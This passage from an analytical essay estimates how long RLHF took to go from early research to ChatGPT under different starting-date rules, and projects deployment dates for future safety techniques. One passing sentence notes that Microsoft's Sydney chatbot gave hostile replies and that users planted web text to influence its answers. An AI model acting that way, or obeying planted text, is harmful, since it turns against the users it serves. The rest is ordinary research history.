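Balas and Boren took their stages from separate studies, one of which gave a range of 6 to 13 years. Morris and colleagues calculated that including this range would change the total from 17 years to between 17 and 23 years.

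Grant and colleagues started with recent papers on five advances in newborn care and traced their citations back through three earlier generations of papers. The four generations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant (which helps premature babies breathe), 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 years for each of the other three advances. In the 17-year cases, the average gap between generations was a little under six years, so adding a fifth generation would have extended the span to about 23 years. The result therefore depended heavily on the decision to stop at four.

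Morris and colleagues suspected that the three figures might agree because longer lags are hard to measure. Citation indexes, other records and people's memories go back only so far, which limits how long a lag studies can detect.

A later review, *How long does biomedical research take*, also notes that the three estimates covered different but overlapping parts of the process. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* reports that the number became common in policy debates after Morris's review, even though that review had criticised it.

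The assumed lag affects estimates of the return on research. One of the British studies that Morris and colleagues discuss estimated that the health benefits of cardiovascular research gave an annual return of 9% on the money invested, assuming a lag of 17 years. With a lag of 10 years the estimate rose to 13%, and with 25 years it fell to 6%.

### Four rules for a starting date

These studies suggest four rules for choosing a starting date: a fixed look-back, the first description, the first working demonstration, and the first demonstration in the field where people will use the technique. Three drug studies in Morris's review, all of which end when a drug is approved or goes on sale, show how much the choice can matter. Cockburn and Henderson counted from the scientific research that made the drug possible and got an average of 28 years, ranging from 11 to 67. Sternitzke counted from the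 first synthesis of the chemical and got 11.5 years, while DiMasi and colleagues counted from the start of clinical testing and got 7.5. The studies covered different drugs, so the starting date may not explain all of the difference, but it probably explains most of it.

A fixed look-back is useful for learning what recent spending has achieved. It treats every technology alike, and researchers can apply it to many at a reasonable cost. But it measures lags poorly, because it can't detect one longer than the limit. Suppose three ideas take 8, 18 and 40 years to come into use. A study that looks back 20 years finds only the first two and reports an average of 13 years, when the true average is 22. The same problem affects Hindsight's finding that directed basic research typically took nine years to reach a weapon's design, since the teams did not look for much older work.

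Counting from the first description shows how long the knowledge was available before anyone used it. The starting date is also fairly easy to check, because descriptions have publication dates. But the count includes time when nobody was trying to develop the technique, as with the chemist's gas. The date also depends on how closely the description must match the eventual product, and with a loose enough standard, researchers can always find an earlier one.

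The first working demonstration is a better starting point for someone who has a prototype and wants to know how long the remaining work will take. Hindsight's events came close to this rule, because each included a first test of feasibility. In a sample of these events, the median delay between having an idea and starting research on it was only a few days, so counting from either moment would make little difference. Getting the idea to work can take much longer, and counting from the demonstration leaves that time out. Researchers also have to decide what counts as working, since a device that works on a laboratory bench may fail on a ship.

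The last rule counts from the first demonstration in the field of use, as DiMasi's study did by starting with tests on patients. It suits a company planning the final stage of development, and it avoids counting years spent on unrelated applications, but it leaves out the time needed to adapt a technique from another field, which may be the slowest part. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Research on a vaccine for a new disease can't begin before the disease appears, but the methods for making the vaccine may be decades older. Seventeen months is a reasonable estimate of how quickly researchers can respond to an epidemic, but not of how long a new kind of vaccine takes to develop.

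Applied to RLHF, these rules lead to different works and very different lags.

### Techniques that never came into use

Hindsight, TRACES and the 2008 medical study started from successes and worked backwards. This creates survivorship bias, because techniques that never came into use have no end date and drop out of the average. Suppose researchers propose ten techniques in the same year, and fifteen years later two are in use, one after 5 years and the other after 11. The average lag of the successes is 8 years. But only one of the ten was in use after 8 years, so a new proposal would probably not be in use by then. The average may also be too low even for successful techniques, because some of the other eight could still come into use later.

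Hindsight acknowledges that it had no control group and did not study failures, which it found hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but produced a great deal of technology used elsewhere. A study of weapons in service would leave out the missile but could still include some of the research behind it.

One way to reduce the bias is to list the candidates before anyone knows how they will turn out. Stern and Simes did this for medical studies by following projects from the day a Sydney hospital's ethics committee approved them. Morris's review gives a range of 3.9 to 5.7 years from approval to publication for studies with positive results. For negative or inconclusive results, the range starts at 6.9 years and has no upper limit, because many of those studies were never published and so would be missing from a sample of published papers.

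*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* followed basic research findings that had looked promising when they were published. Five had led to a licensed clinical use, but only one of those was used extensively. Findings moved into human studies about eight times as fast if an original author worked in industry, though the true figure could be anywhere from three to nineteen times. A finding that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years probably never would.

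## How the lag changes with the starting date

Across the six main candidate starting dates, the lag to ChatGPT ranges from about two years to twenty-one and a half. The table also gives the lag to 27 January 2022, when OpenAI announced InstructGPT.

| Starting point | Starting date | Lag to ChatGPT (30 November 2022) | In years | Years to InstructGPT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot | 28 May 2001 | 21 years, 6 months, 2 days | 21.5 | 20.7 | 4% |
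| TAMER | 9 August 2008 | 14 years, 3 months, 21 days | 14.3 | 13.5 | 6% |
| The Athens papers | 5 September 2011 | 11 years, 2 months, 25 days | 11.2 | 10.4 | 7% |
| Christiano and colleagues | 12 June 2017 | 5 years, 5 months, 18 days | 5.5 | 4.6 | 15% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 19 September 2019 | 3 years, 2 months, 11 days | 3.2 | 2.4 | 26% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 September 2020 | 2 years, 2 months, 28 days | 2.2 | 1.4 | 37% |

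The dates up to 2011 are the opening days of conferences, while the later ones are the dates of preprints or announcements. This makes the older lags look slightly too short by comparison. The Cobot team had finished collecting its data more than seven months before its conference, and the lag for Christiano and colleagues' method would be about half a year shorter if it were also counted from a conference.

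Ending the count with InstructGPT in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, hardly changes the long lags, but it cuts the shortest from 27 months to 17. The longest lag is then almost fifteen times the shortest, up from almost ten times. January 2022 is a poor end date anyway, because OpenAI's customers were then getting models trained without a reward model. Still, anyone who says that RLHF took two years needs to specify which product they mean, which is unnecessary for a lag of fourteen years.

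### Applying the rules from other fields

With a fixed look-back, the starting date depends on the limit. Project Hindsight's teams would have gone back to their general limit of twenty years, because ChatGPT's predecessor, GPT-3, used no cruder form of RLHF. That puts the cutoff at November 2002, so Cobot is eighteen months too early and TAMER is the start. With a ten-year limit, the start is 2017.

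Counting from the first description gives 2008 or 2011, depending on the definition of RLHF, and 2001 only on the loosest one.

If TAMER is accepted as RLHF, measuring from the first working demonstration does not change the lag, because the 2008 paper already reported agents that nine people had trained. The lag is less clear if RLHF started with the Athens papers, because their experts were computer programs. The next work in the table, which had people make the comparisons, came five years and nine months later.

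If the field of use is general language models, the first demonstration is Ziegler's 2019 paper. The 2020 paper was more successful, but the drug study that used this rule counted from the start of tests on patients, whether or not they went well. The lag starts in 2020 only if the demonstration must also have clearly worked. If the field is answering whatever customers ask, the first demonstration is InstructGPT and the lag is ten months.

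Recent papers on alignment differ in the same way about when RLHF began, although they give its history as background and don't calculate a lag. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) credits Christiano and colleagues with the founding framework, which implies a lag of five and a half years. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins its timeline of alignment methods in 2022, with RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues documented it. A reader who took 2022 as the year RLHF was proposed would conclude that it reached ChatGPT in less than a year.

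### What filled the fourteen years

A lag includes both work on the technique and time spent waiting for other technology. In 2008, RLHF still lacked deep reinforcement learning and general language models, which it would later depend on.

DeepMind described its Deep Q-Network, an agent that learned Atari games from the screen, in a preprint in December 2013 and in *Nature* in February 2015. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Using the *Nature* paper as the date for deep reinforcement learning, the years from TAMER to ChatGPT divide as follows:

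| Period | Years | What arrived at the end | Work on the method meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 to February 2015 | 6.5 | Deep reinforcement learning | Training on reward models; learning from comparisons |
| February 2015 to February 2019 | 4.0 | GPT-2 | The 2017 method; a failed language prototype |
| February 2019 to May 2020 | 1.3 | GPT-3 | The first paper on language models; better labelling |
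| May 2020 to November 2022 | 2.5 | ChatGPT | Summaries that people preferred; InstructGPT; dialogue data |

A rough way to separate waiting from work is to count time as waiting if the next big step depended on technology that did not yet exist. On that basis, 8.2 years were waiting, with 6.5 years for deep reinforcement learning and, after the 2017 preprint, another 1.7 for GPT-2. In the other 6.1 years, researchers had what they needed for the next step. If deep reinforcement learning arrived with the 2013 preprint instead, the split is about even, at 7.0 years of waiting and 7.3 of everything else.

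The 8.2 years probably overstate the delay caused by the missing technology. Knox and Stone discovered positive circuits in those years, and Akrour and colleagues worked out the loop that the 2017 paper built on. Even if deep networks had been ready in 2008, someone would still have had to do that research.

Some of the delay between the Deep Q-Network and the 2017 paper looks like neglect, because the method was possible but few people thought it worth trying. Lambert writes that the 2017 paper followed soon after the Deep Q-Network, but the gap was more than two years even counting from the *Nature* paper. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations.

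For language models, time spent waiting is harder to separate from time spent working. Christiano and Radford's abandoned prototype of mid-2017 used LSTMs, an older kind of network. The transformer, the design behind the GPT models, appeared that year. Lambert's lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* places GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. Meanwhile, Geoffrey Irving, who had joined the OpenAI team in mid-2017, expanded the project in 2018, and his team had to build much of the infrastructure for working with large language models while others at the company were building GPT-2. The team published its paper seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

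Large language models also gave people a reason to want the method. *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher's memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, describes a surge of interest in practical safety research starting in 2020. It says the wider field became interested in alignment because alignment methods were useful for large language models, rather than out of curiosity or worry about catastrophe.

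After the 2020 paper, some of Christiano's team began trying to put the results into production. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT almost seventeen months after the paper. The method was then no longer the obvious obstacle, but OpenAI still had to collect conversations, train on them and decide to offer a free chatbot to everyone. ChatGPT came out ten months after InstructGPT.

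### Whether the early work brought deployment forward

A long lag might mean that a technique needs years of development, or that its inventors started well before anyone could use it. Christiano addressed this in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. He thought that as language models became more valuable, someone was increasingly certain to apply RLHF to them. His team had applied RLHF before doing so mattered much commercially, and others would have done it later.

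Christiano gave ChatGPT as an example. He believed that John Schulman's team had built it. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano expected that he would have used RLHF, or something equally good, even without the earlier work.

One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this unconvincing because Schulman was also motivated by safety and worked at the same company. The commenter wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations without such links, and pointed out that the one other laboratory with an RLHF pipeline, Anthropic, employed many of the same people. This is a good objection, and it also applies to DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, since DeepMind had helped develop the 2017 method.

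If Christiano is right, the 5.5-year lag partly reflects how early his team began. Suppose nobody had thought of RLHF until GPT-3 came out in May 2020, and another team had then developed it by the end of 2023. The lag would have been about 3.5 years, but the technique would have reached the public a year later. A shorter lag can therefore accompany later deployment, and the deployment date is what matters to someone who wants a safety technique ready by a certain time.

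The commenters also disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought the switch to RLHF between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 had brought real but modest improvements. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users and made it easy to try, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

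His critic replied that example dialogues give a company less control over what a chatbot says than RLHF does, and that controversial replies had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. As evidence, the critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. If Microsoft had trained Sydney on conversations without RLHF, as an outside observer guessed, then RLHF determined whether a chatbot was a viable product.

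Sydney is weak evidence, however. Another commenter noted that it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither had been through RLHF, so Microsoft may have trained Sydney badly. Sydney also searched the web, where users planted text to influence its answers. The two davinci models are also hard to compare, because OpenAI may have trained them on different data.

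Work on a safety technique may also speed up the AI progress it is meant to prepare for. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He estimated a speedup of one to four weeks from the release of ChatGPT as a whole. His critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. These are guesses, and Christiano called some of his own wild, but even sixteen weeks is short compared with the years between the possible starting dates.

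Christiano found the argument about timing the most compelling one against his work. Most of the techniques meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with models up to GPT-3 and seemed to start working only afterwards, so researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that worked at a smaller scale.

### A technique proposed in December 2026

If researchers published a new safety technique on 7 December 2026 and it took exactly as long as RLHF to reach a public product, it would do so on the date in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows when researchers would have to propose a technique for it to be in use by the end of June 2029.

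| Lag counted from | In use if proposed on 7 December 2026 | Latest proposal for use by the end of June 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | March 2029 | April 2027 |
| 2019 | February 2030 | April 2026 |
| 2017 | May 2032 | January 2024 |
| 2011 | March 2038 | April 2018 |
| 2008 | March 2041 | March 2015 |
| 2001 | June 2048 | December 2007 |

Irving started the OpenAI team behind the 2019 paper and is now chief scientist of Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence. In an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 29 June 2026, he said that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, which puts the later end of his forecast at June 2029. He thinks that the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI becomes more capable than people.

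Only the 2020 lag is short enough for Irving's dates. With that lag, the technique would come into use less than four months before the end of his window, which is eight months too late if superintelligence arrives at the start. The 2020 lag is also optimistic for a new idea, because it suits a technique that has already clearly worked on a language model. The 2017 lag better fits a technique whose inventors have a working method but haven't tried it on the systems it is meant for. With that lag, they would have had to publish it by January 2024. Someone who takes Irving's dates seriously, and expects other techniques to take as long as RLHF, should therefore concentrate on bringing existing techniques into use.

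Forethought considers a much slower scenario, intended for planning rather than as a prediction, in which AI research and development is fully automated only at the end of 2045. The AI safety community would have about twenty more years to improve its strategy and accumulate resources, though good ways to spend money might be scarce by then. Every lag in the table except Cobot's would end before that date, and one as long as TAMER's would end almost five years before it. The gap between the two cases is probably larger than the difference between their dates, because AI research would probably be fully automated before superintelligence arrived.

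If the technique does little good until every leading company uses it, the wait extends past the first release. It took roughly another year after ChatGPT for every leading company to use RLHF, and a similar delay would move March 2029 to the spring of 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a wider range for AI coding assistants, which became widespread among software developers one to four years after their release.

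### One success, with older tools

Any estimate extrapolated from these dates relies on a single technique, which people study because it succeeded. This leaves out techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right. When Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, he wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. Five and a half years later, Christiano still called debate a plausible approach for future systems. A list of lags for alignment techniques then in use would have included RLHF but not debate, although the same people at OpenAI had been interested in both.

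Lags may be shorter for new techniques because language models already exist. Without the 1.7-year wait for GPT-2, the 2017 method's lag falls to 3.8 years, and a technique proposed in December 2026 would come into use in September 2030 instead of May 2032. Without its 8.2-year wait, TAMER's lag falls to 6.1 years, which gives January 2033 instead of March 2041. The two estimates are then a little over two years apart instead of almost nine.

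Some recent techniques have spread faster still. Direct preference optimisation went from publication to successful open models in about half a year, less than a tenth of the lag for the 2017 method. According to Lambert, the breakthrough came once developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller updates at each step. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the dominant method for open models in 2023 and 2024.

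But direct preference optimisation is a simpler way of doing what RLHF already did, and its developers could use existing pretrained models, datasets and tests. Half a year is a reasonable guess for an improvement of that kind, but a poor guide to how long an idea would take if it needed new data or a different way of supervising models.

Even once language models exist, they may not be good enough for a given technique. Christiano had expected debate, and related methods that break a hard question into easier ones, to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He later thought the models would have had to be about a hundred times larger. The inventors of a technique meant for systems much more capable than those of 2026 might likewise be unable to test it properly until such systems existed.

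Lags could also become longer if outsiders had to approve changes to AI systems. OpenAI could put RLHF into ChatGPT without waiting for outsiders, but medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years before widespread use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regulators have to approve it, hospitals have to integrate it and doctors have to learn to use it.
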